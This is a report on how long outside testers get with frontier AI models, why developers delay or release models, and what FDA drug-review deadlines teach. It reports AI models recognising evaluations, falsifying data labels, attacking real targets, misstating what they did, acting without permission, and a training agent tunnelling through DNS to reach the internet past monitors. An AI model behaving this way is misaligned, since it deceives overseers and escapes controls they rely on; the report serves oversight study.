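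Testing times in the table don't fall steadily after 2024. METR had six days with o1-preview, seven with GPT-4.5, about three weeks with GPT-5 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models went from less than a week to eight days and then to three working days. Comparisons between testers are less reliable because they do different jobs. Attacking a model's safeguards can take much longer than these evaluations. For example, four private organisations spent more than a month attacking those of GPT-5.6.

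Developers have also had little time to act on the results. METR finished its work on o1-preview three days before the model's release. It shared preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before launch, and on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days before. The UK institute's work on Opus 4.5 ended about four days before Anthropic released it. METR's seven days of access to GPT-4.5 ran until about launch day. A developer can postpone a launch within a few days, but can hardly retrain a model and test the new version in that time.

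### Six months for GPT-4, days for o3

The claim that testing shrank from months to days comes mainly from one newspaper report. On 10 April 2025, six days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company was giving testers only days to evaluate its newest models. Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) notes that the newspaper had eight sources, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, who said they would normally get several months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes a passage in which one current tester called the change "reckless" and thought OpenAI should become more cautious as its models improved.

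GPT-4, the usual comparison, had six months of testing. The Financial Times reported that testers did not discover some of its dangerous capabilities until two months into that period. Automated attackers might find them faster today, but no testing window in the table since GPT-4o is even half that long.

The newspaper's sources also described less thorough tests. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse such as making biological weapons. These tests involve fine-tuning the model, or training it further on a custom dataset, to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts might miss. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A developer can skip such tests without shortening the testing period.

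OpenAI defended its pace, saying that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints it gave testers were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI also pointed out that there was no agreed standard for things like fine-tuning.

Testing time probably fell a lot after GPT-4, but by less than the headline figures of six months and a few days suggest. Six months is the length of the whole GPT-4 testing period, and nobody has published how long each outside expert had the model. METR had only six days with o1-preview, but it had at least 15 with o3.

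### What testers could not finish

TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's acknowledgment that it evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple agent scaffolds. METR expected that more effort would produce higher scores, so its results were a lower limit on o3's abilities. The UK institute's work on a better scaffold, described earlier, took two weeks, which is nearly all of the 15 days METR had.

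Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it ran out of time. It received an early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much more without substantial further experiments, which would take "a significant amount of time" to develop. Anthropic published a statement, co-written by Apollo, that nobody should treat these tests as evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned.

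Anthropic released the model on 5 February. It would have met a rule that required only that Apollo get access before launch. A rule that required a completed assessment would have delayed the release, perhaps for a long time; Apollo didn't say how many weeks it needed.

The UK institute did report on Opus 4.6 after three working days. It found no sabotage of safety research in its set of tasks. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute showed the model two conversations and asked which was an evaluation, it was right 80% of the time, up from 72%. The institute cautioned that the model's greater ability to recognise tests, while mentioning them less often, could affect the results, and that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

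Seven months later, Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, including two with fast access to a version whose reasoning Apollo could read. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified none in another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. But across all of Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Three days was apparently too short to build tests that Astra would consistently take for real work. Because of Astra's awareness and the short window, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

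The UK institute had too little time with Astra to finish its agentic tests of how well monitors can catch misbehaviour. In simpler tests, Astra followed instructions about what to include in its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute thought such abilities could help Astra evade monitoring, but hadn't tested whether it succeeded. OpenAI ran its own agentic tests, but the results lacked independent confirmation.

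In simulated hacking exercises whose rules didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in two of 500. At launch, the institute was also still running experiments to find out whether Astra acted this way because it had noticed that the targets were simulated.

Developers' own staff are short of time too. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for its own evaluations "under time pressure", and acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this to influence the results. The company did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but warned that if schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

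### Why the windows are hard to compare

The list by miclchen includes only models with a stated or approximate testing window, so it may not represent the whole industry. A developer might not disclose a window because it was embarrassingly short or because nobody asked. Some tests also took place after release. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates its Claude 3.7 assessment to 4 April 2025, but Anthropic released the model in February, so METR may not have done that week of work before launch.

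The length of access also differs from the time spent testing. CAISI's week with Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days" of red-teaming, and OpenAI and METR gave different lengths for the same work on o3. The number of testers matters too. Microsoft's red team had more than 70 experts work on GPT-5, though the team isn't independent because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI.

Testers can work faster if the developer tells them what it already knows. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on assurances that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. This can save weeks of work, but the tester has to trust the developer. The developer can also attach conditions to the arrangement. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its GPT-5 report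 before publication.

The table leaves out most of the testing that developers do themselves. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 during training, and OpenAI restricted internal use of Astra before making it more widely available to staff. Outside testers see little of this work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* found that most of them have had no access to developers' live internal systems.

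Time limits within a test can also affect its results. In one of Anthropic's trials, biology experts used a model to write a protocol for making a virus that is difficult to produce, and graders counted the critical failures in the protocol. Fewer failures meant the model was potentially more dangerous.

| Model | Time allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
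| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

Opus 4.6 looked less helpful than the older Opus 4.5, but Anthropic acknowledged that some of the gap might be because Opus 4.6's users had one day less. All three results were well above 1.8, the minimum needed for Anthropic to use the trial to rule out the danger.

OpenAI's point about automation has some merit. One part of its automated attacks on Astra used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100 chips, which would take 20 hours on 10,000 chips. The larger figure for GPT-5.6, more than 700,000 hours, doesn't show that OpenAI tested Astra less, because the Astra figure covers only the computing used by the model under attack, and OpenAI says its automated attackers have become more efficient.

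Testers often examine a version that the developer never releases. Biology red-teaming and expert trials take longer, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.6, then used automated tests to check that the final model had similar abilities. The UK institute later found that its results from an early snapshot seemed to hold for the final model too. Such checks make early testing more useful, but they are most reliable for what automated tests can measure.

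Red-teamers tested a series of GPT-4o snapshots from early March 2024 until late June, about six weeks after launch. They had plenty of time, but spent much of it on versions that OpenAI was still changing. Apollo had a near-final version of Astra, but only for three days. To give testers a long time with the final model, a developer has to delay its release after finishing it.

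## What has led developers to hold a model back or let it go?

Developers have held back several models that were finished or nearly finished, and have launched others while some of their own testers had doubts. To compare these decisions, it helps to ask whether the company had set a date before the results came in, what condition it stated, who decided, and what ended the wait. This section covers only decisions made by the companies themselves, though governments have also kept models off the market.

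The public record probably makes developers look more cautious than they are. A company has good reason to announce a delay that makes it look responsible, while accounts of rushed launches mostly come from leaks and lawsuits.

### A launch date set before the tests

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later the Washington Post reported, in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (2024), that OpenAI's leaders had chosen the date first and that the safety team then had about a week to test for catastrophic risks. According to the article, OpenAI sent out invitations to the launch party before staff knew whether the model was safe to release.

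That week was spent on tests under the Preparedness Framework, which was then only five months old. This is consistent with outside red-teamers having two and a half months with GPT-4o, because they were attacking a series of snapshots. OpenAI told the Post that it hadn't cut corners, though it admitted the launch was stressful for staff. A member of the preparedness team said the tests met the framework's requirements, but that this was not the best way to do them.

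OpenAI had an exit criterion. Under its framework at the time, it could deploy a model only if the risk after safeguards was no higher than "medium", and it rated GPT-4o as medium. Nobody has shown that OpenAI ignored a failed test. The effect of the fixed date was less visible. It left only a week for testing, which gives a serious fault little chance to turn up. In the earlier example of a hidden flaw, a week of testing that found nothing lowered the chance that the flaw existed only from 10% to 7.6%.

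The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, went further than the Post when they sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that its chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the launch forward to beat Google and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death.

Similar allegations concern the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft that reviewed new models before release. In 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's review. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in the Wall Street Journal, Altman told OpenAI's directors in 2022 that the board had approved three new GPT-4 features, but Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof and found approval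 for only one. Hagey's account of Altman's conduct draws on people who had fallen out with him. The Bing test is firmer evidence, and it shows that a model could reach users without the board's review.

### Good scores and uneasy testers

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed almost anything they proposed. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the episode, reports that the standard evaluations looked good and that users in a trial liked the update. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) that could have confirmed their concern. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, a decision it later described as "the wrong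 call".

A waiting period would have helped only if someone had used it to investigate the expert testers' hunch, because another month of the same evaluations would have produced the same good scores. A rule requiring OpenAI to resolve those testers' objections before launch would probably have stopped the update, even though none of the testers had quantified the problem.

OpenAI then changed its conditions for release. It said it would treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even if it could measure them only roughly and user trials looked good.

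Almost 17 months later, OpenAI cancelled a model on such grounds. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal on 28 September, reported that the company dropped the release after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

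By cancelling, OpenAI gave up a model that, according to Zeff, wrote better than its earlier ones and was better at finishing difficult tasks without help. But the October date was only an internal plan, which is easier to abandon than a date customers are counting on. OpenAI said it would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable, but it didn't promise to repair this one.

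OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Jain's explanation suggests that the company judged the model at least partly against its predecessor. That's a practical standard, since comparing two models on the same tests is much easier than showing that either is safe. But if OpenAI compared two equally good models on 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one apparent regression. If it allowed a margin to avoid this, each model in a series could be slightly worse than the last and still pass. And if the predecessor was already unsafe, matching it would be little evidence that the new model is safe.

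Scientists who commented the next day mostly approved. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it "peculiar that we even debate this". He added that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted a way to find out how OpenAI had reached the decision. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily fix the underlying problem, so a developer needs evidence that the improvement holds outside those tests. By that standard, it wouldn't be enough for a successor to pass the same two sets of tests.

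### Delays without a new date

In summer 2025, OpenAI twice postponed the launch of an open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download and run. The first delay came in June, when Sam Altman said the research team had made an unexpected advance. On 12 July, with the launch due the following week, he postponed it again to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. "We are not yet sure how long it will take us," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

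Altman's reason for the postponement was that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering GPT-4o update within days, but it could never withdraw a model that people had copied to their own machines, so the most it could do was test before release. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) described the model as one of OpenAI's most anticipated releases of the year, so postponing it had some drawback.

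OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks late. It had first trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version didn't reach its High threshold. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had skipped this kind of fine-tuning test for its newer models a few months earlier. The delay had an exit criterion but no estimated date, though news reports called it "indefinite". The criterion was vague when Altman announced it, and became clear only when OpenAI published what it had done.

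Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview for much longer. Staff began using a first version on 24 February 2026. In April the company announced the model but gave it only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said it would need safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs before it offered models of this class to everyone. In July, Mythos Preview still wasn't available to the public. The company had never set a release date, and outsiders couldn't tell how close the safeguards were to being ready.

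OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra, but resolved it in less than a month. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company was expanding its safety tests and had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI had just concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking abilities. By 1 September it was ready for a limited release. Fortune (2026) noted that Astra was the first model OpenAI had planned to release at the Critical threshold, meaning it could find and exploit previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement.

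OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections because it could not rule out the risk, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. OpenAI's framework allows release once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so the finding that Astra was more dangerous than any earlier model changed the safeguards it needed but didn't settle whether it could be released. Outsiders could see that the launch was limited, but not what level of protection OpenAI would have considered too low.

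### Pauses that followed incidents

Three of the documented pauses in 2026 began after models did something their developers hadn't authorised. These pauses stopped training or testing and affected releases only indirectly.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for work that involved executing code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work separately, allowing each to resume once it met new security rules. Some work resumed fairly quickly, but on 18 August OpenAI reported that a significant number of jobs were still on hold and that it was moving safety research to the new systems first. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was one part of this longer stoppage. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20%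 to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

The next day, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models "for several weeks" after two incidents that came to light in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). One was the UK institute's hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 acted against real targets. Anthropic described the pause in the past tense at the start of September, so it had probably begun before the Axios article.

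OpenAI's next pause is the best documented. On 20 September an agent in training was trying to identify the author of some blog posts. Ordinary searches had failed, and the agent had no permission to use the live internet. It found that it could get replies from an outside chatbot by hiding questions in requests to the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. 罗 (2026), in *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, describes how the agent first tested the channel by asking for the capital of France.

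OpenAI's monitors flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. Under OpenAI's rules from August, staff were supposed to pause the activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. According to 罗, the run didn't stop automatically as the emergency plan required, and the team was confused about whether to halt it until someone shut it down by hand. The monitoring meant to catch this kind of traffic didn't cover that training environment, and other monitors had failed to flag earlier attempts correctly.

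OpenAI had a clear criterion, a time limit and a default, but still didn't stop in time. The rule depended on people quickly making a decision with significant downsides while they were unsure what had happened.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. It announced the pause on 26 September, when more than half of it had passed, and set no public end date. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI investigated the cause and added blocking at two independent layers of the network. The pause ended after these repairs, so its length depended on how long the work took.

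### OpenAI's staged reviews

The changes that followed made it easier to stop a model and harder to start one. If OpenAI's monitors now detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. Staff can also use a central system, called the Control Room, to cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds. For frontier research, the output also stops if the Control Room fails, whereas in July a broken control could leave a model running.

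OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, while the pause was still in force. The paper argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. A full safety case is still a goal, because a more capable model can behave in ways that are hard to predict from the previous one.

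The three-stage system in *Managing frontier AI risk* extends these reviews to the rest of a model's life. According to 日本時事新聞, the company may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence doesn't meet its standard.

The Safety Advisory Group can check the decision at each stage, and it also settles disagreements about whether to publish an incident. The stages set the order of the reviews and what each must consider, but not how long the reviews take or what score is good enough. If OpenAI had used this system for GPT-4o in 2024, it might have caught problems during internal use, but leaders could still have set the launch date first and rushed the reviews to meet it.

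### At least six weeks, or until Anthropic is satisfied

On 30 November, Amodei announced two easily confused decisions, one of which concerned models that Anthropic could otherwise release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had paused general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up with development. The pause has no set end date and lasts until Anthropic's misuse classifiers improve.

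In the other decision, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for a new model from November to January. Amodei said the company could wait longer if it was "not satisfied" with its progress on safety and security by then. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes this condition, which many headlines about a "six-week delay" left out. January is therefore only an estimate of when Anthropic will be satisfied. The delay could be much longer if the work goes badly, but the announcement has no provision for starting early if it goes well.

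Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may also hold back more progress than it would have a year earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, six weeks of lost progress equals 12 weeks at the old pace. That is an upper limit, because other research continues and Anthropic can still improve models it has already pretrained.

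When Anthropic delayed pretraining, it also transferred over 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to safety-related projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Without extra safety work, a delay would only postpone the same risks. The tradeoff is that those employees are no longer improving the next product.

Investors didn't seem to mind that Anthropic was slowing down, though a company might expect them to. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although a single day's trading can have many causes. Customers could keep using the existing models, and OpenAI, its closest rival, had already lost time that autumn, so slowing down probably put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than it would have six months earlier.

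### What the company does with a model it holds back

Delaying a public release, unlike delaying training, lets the developer keep using the model. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a summer 2026 essay on the blog AI Futures Notes, argues that such delays may do harm unless the company also slows internal use and development. If a company automates its research with a new model that has unintended goals, the model can pass them on to a more capable successor. Careful testing before the successor's release then comes too late, because the successor may be able to hide its goals or escape.

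The essay also describes what people outside the company lose when a developer holds a model back. Outside researchers can't study the most capable models, defenders can't use them, and the public doesn't see how fast AI is improving. Giving a few partners access, as in Project Glasswing, avoids only some of these losses. The author thought that models as capable as Mythos posed a low risk of global catastrophe, and that Anthropic should therefore have released Mythos soon after training it.

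There are also good arguments for holding a model back, several of which the essay acknowledges. Delay gives defenders time before criminals get the model, and makes it harder for rivals to copy its abilities or use it in their own research. It might also make it easier to limit internal use later. The strength of the argument depends largely on which danger is greater. Delaying release helps if the main worry is a criminal using the model next month, but it does nothing to prevent a misaligned model from helping to build the next one.

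The incidents of July 2026 support the essay's main point, since models did serious damage during tests while their developers were holding similar models back from the public. But the incidents don't show that releasing those models sooner would have been safer.

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping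 a model internal doesn't make it safe.

A company that never releases its best model doesn't have to meet its release criterion. It could use the model for research indefinitely unless another rule covers internal use, such as Anthropic's planned 14-day wait before using new frontier models for capabilities research.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can see whether a company has released a model, but checking whether it has met the condition for release is much harder. Anthropic's classifier condition is among the easier ones to check, because the company can add improved classifiers to models already on the market, where outside experts can attack them. The experts would still need to know how much improvement Anthropic considers enough.

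The conditions for pretraining are harder to verify. A company can't publish a full account of its security without helping thieves, and METR has already doubted whether Anthropic's methods can detect serious misalignment. Even the date may be difficult to confirm. A commenter on the post by StanislavKrym asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. That offers some protection, but only if an employee knows the plan and is willing to speak.

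Outside assessors working inside the companies could do better, because they could confirm that a training run hasn't started and see the evidence when the company decides that the run may start. OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it had begun these assessments with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had also started working with embedded evaluators, and he wants them to have access similar to an employee's.

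Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Most decisions so far have been ad hoc. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers have shared safety standards.

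In each case below, the developer itself judged whether it had met its own condition. Only Anthropic's delay to pretraining had a stated minimum length.

| Decision | Date set before the results? | Stated condition | Who decided | What ended the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Yes, reportedly | Risk no higher than "medium" | OpenAI's leaders; a lawsuit alleges Altman overruled staff | No wait |
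| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | None reported | Good evaluations and user trials; nothing on sycophancy | OpenAI, despite some testers' doubts | No wait; withdrawal began after three days |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Yes, then dropped | More safety tests and a review of high-risk areas | OpenAI; Altman announced it | Tests of a deliberately dangerous version |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | No | Safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs | Anthropic | Still unreleased to the public in July |
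| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | None reported | Stricter security and sufficient safeguards | OpenAI | Limited release after 27 days |
| OpenAI's training pause, August 2026 | None reported | Safer research systems and wider monitoring | OpenAI | Two weeks of work; the largest run stayed on hold |
| Anthropic's training pause, summer 2026 | None reported | None reported | Anthropic | Resumed after several weeks |
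| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | None reported | Find and close the route to the internet | OpenAI | Two new layers of blocking |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Yes, an October target | OpenAI's safety "bar", including comparison with the previous model | OpenAI | Cancelled |
| Anthropic's general releases, November 2026 | No | Better misuse classifiers | Anthropic | Still in force |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run, November 2026 | Yes, January at the earliest | Anthropic is "satisfied" with security and alignment | Anthropic | Still in force |

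## What have drug regulators learned from clocks and standards?

AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether they have met their conditions for release. A drug company in the United States has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has used both clocks and standards since 1938. The FDA's record shows how well each kind of rule withstands pressure from a company or a president to move quickly.

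### When silence meant approval

In 1937 an untested medicine killed more than 100 Americans. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency didn't object within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, began reviewing drugs for the FDA in August 1960. In an oral history published by the agency, she recalls that a drug was also approved "if we forgot that the 60 days had elapsed". Staff received a reminder on day 59, but she understood that the agency had once missed a deadline anyway. Her group had about a dozen medical officers, several of them part-time.

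That September her supervisors gave her an application from the American firm Richardson-Merrell for thalidomide, a sleeping pill already on sale in much of Europe. She was the newest reviewer, and they expected the review to be easy. Kelsey thought many of the clinical reports were more like testimonials than scientific studies. The chemist working with her found unsettled questions and mistranslations from German. The pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed the drug poorly, so their tolerance of large doses might not show that it was safe.

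None of this proved that thalidomide was dangerous. But a reviewer could also call an application incomplete if she listed what was missing. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* describes the first such letter, which Kelsey sent on 10 November 1960, just as her time ran out. The letter restarted the 60-day clock. The historian John Swann says in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) that this happened several times because Kelsey kept asking for evidence.

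Early in 1961 she read a letter in the British Medical Journal about patients who had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for some time. If a few months of the drug could do this to an adult, she reasoned, up to nine months of exposure might harm a fetus. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. The company offered to put a warning on the label, and it was frustrated that it might miss a second Christmas, apparently the best season for selling sedatives. On 30 November 1961 Merrell told the FDA that the German maker was withdrawing thalidomide. The drug had caused birth defects in thousands of babies.

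The original 60 days would have run out more than a year before that phone call. Kelsey hadn't discovered the birth defects, and she later said her objections were "really on theoretical grounds", because there was no evidence that the drug was safe. The delay protected Americans because doctors elsewhere used the time to find the harm. The law had given the FDA only 60 days, and Kelsey gained the rest by continuing to insist on a standard of evidence. To do so, she had to write another letter with good reasons before each deadline.

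The law also had a large gap, because it blocked sales but let companies distribute a drug for testing. It gave no detailed rules for overseeing those tests, Swann says in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of 'Thalidomide Babies'*. Merrell had named 30 or 40 investigators to the FDA, but it had supplied thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors and told some of them that they needn't bother much about keeping records. The FDA later linked ten cases of severe limb defects to these supplies, and at least seven more to thalidomide obtained overseas. An AI rule that covers only public release leaves the same kind of gap for internal deployment and for release to selected partners.

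### From no objection to approval

In October 1962 Congress required companies to wait for FDA approval before selling a new drug, however long that took, so an overworked reviewer could no longer release a drug by missing a deadline. The law also made Kelsey's demand for evidence the general rule. Companies now had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to submit their plans for human trials before running them.

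The old default still applies at an earlier stage. A company that wants to try a new drug on people sends the FDA its animal data and its plan for the trial, then waits 30 days. If the agency hasn't put the trial on hold by then, the trial can begin. The FDA can also clear it sooner.

| Step | Clock | What happens if the clock runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a new drug, 1938 to 1962 | 60 days | The company may sell it |
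| Starting human trials, today | 30 days | The company may start |
| Selling a new drug, today | A goal of 6 or 10 months | The drug stays off the market until the FDA decides |

It makes sense to treat first trials and approvals for sale differently. A first trial usually involves a few dozen volunteers under medical supervision, and the FDA can stop it at any time, so the damage is limited if a reviewer misses something. If the FDA wrongly approves a drug for sale, millions of people could take it before anyone notices the mistake.

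The goals of six and ten months come from a 1992 law under which drug companies pay fees and the FDA promises faster reviews in return. The agency aims to decide 90% of ordinary applications within ten months and priority ones within six. For many new drugs, the clock now starts only after a 60-day check that the application is complete. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

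These goals are the reverse of a waiting period, because they limit how long the regulator can take and set no minimum on anything the company does. The FDA can meet a goal by either approving or refusing a drug, and if it misses the goal, the drug stays blocked. The deadline therefore doesn't formally change the standard of evidence. But the reviewers who apply that standard know the deadline, and economists and political scientists have tried to measure whether this changes their decisions.

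### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The best-known attempt is *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn. They compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before their deadlines with other drugs approved since the fee law. Of the drugs approved close to a deadline, 14% later had a severe safety problem, meaning that they left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest, compared with 3% of the others.

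The FDA disputed the data. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, admitted that his team had omitted four or five black-box warnings, but said the agency's own records had "missed a whole bunch" of them. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for approvals from 1993 to 2005. Of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% had a severe problem, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The corrected rate was three times as high for drugs approved near a deadline, down from nearly five times as high before the correction.

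Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. The difference between the two percentages is ten points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly two to 18. With so few drugs involved, the two sides understandably argued over individual warnings.

The cause of the difference is also unclear. A drug with a worrying side effect takes longer to review, so it is more likely to still be under review as the deadline approaches. In that case, the drug's safety problem would explain its late approval, and the deadline would not have caused the problem. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more data and again found that decisions piled up before deadlines, and that drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that this analysis left out obvious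 confounding variables and contained several clear errors. Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had challenged the first study. Both sides had a stake in the answer, and neither could run an experiment to test whether deadlines caused the safety problems.

### Surges in December

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoided part of this difficulty by looking at dates that are not legal deadlines, such as the end of the year. These dates have no obvious connection to a drug's side effects.

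Cohen and colleagues collected 3,312 American drug approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. If regulators spread their approvals evenly, about 8.5% would fall in December, but 15% did in the United States and 21% elsewhere. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month. American approvals surged in the week before Thanksgiving and Asian ones in the week before Lunar New Year, but neither surged before the other's holiday. The FDA reports its output for a year ending in September, so an official quota wouldn't explain a rush in December. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers simply like to finish pending work before a break.

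Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved the same year for the same disease. The pattern was stronger in years when reviewers had more to catch up on. When December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, each December drug had about 10% more reports in the United States.

The researchers also tested explanations other than hurried review. December drugs were no more chemically novel than others, so they weren't riskier for that reason. Companies didn't seem to be timing weak applications for a busy month, because drugs due for a decision in December had no more reports than others. Only drugs actually approved in December had more. Reviewers also set doses and write warnings, so a hurried reviewer could do harm even with a drug that deserved approval.

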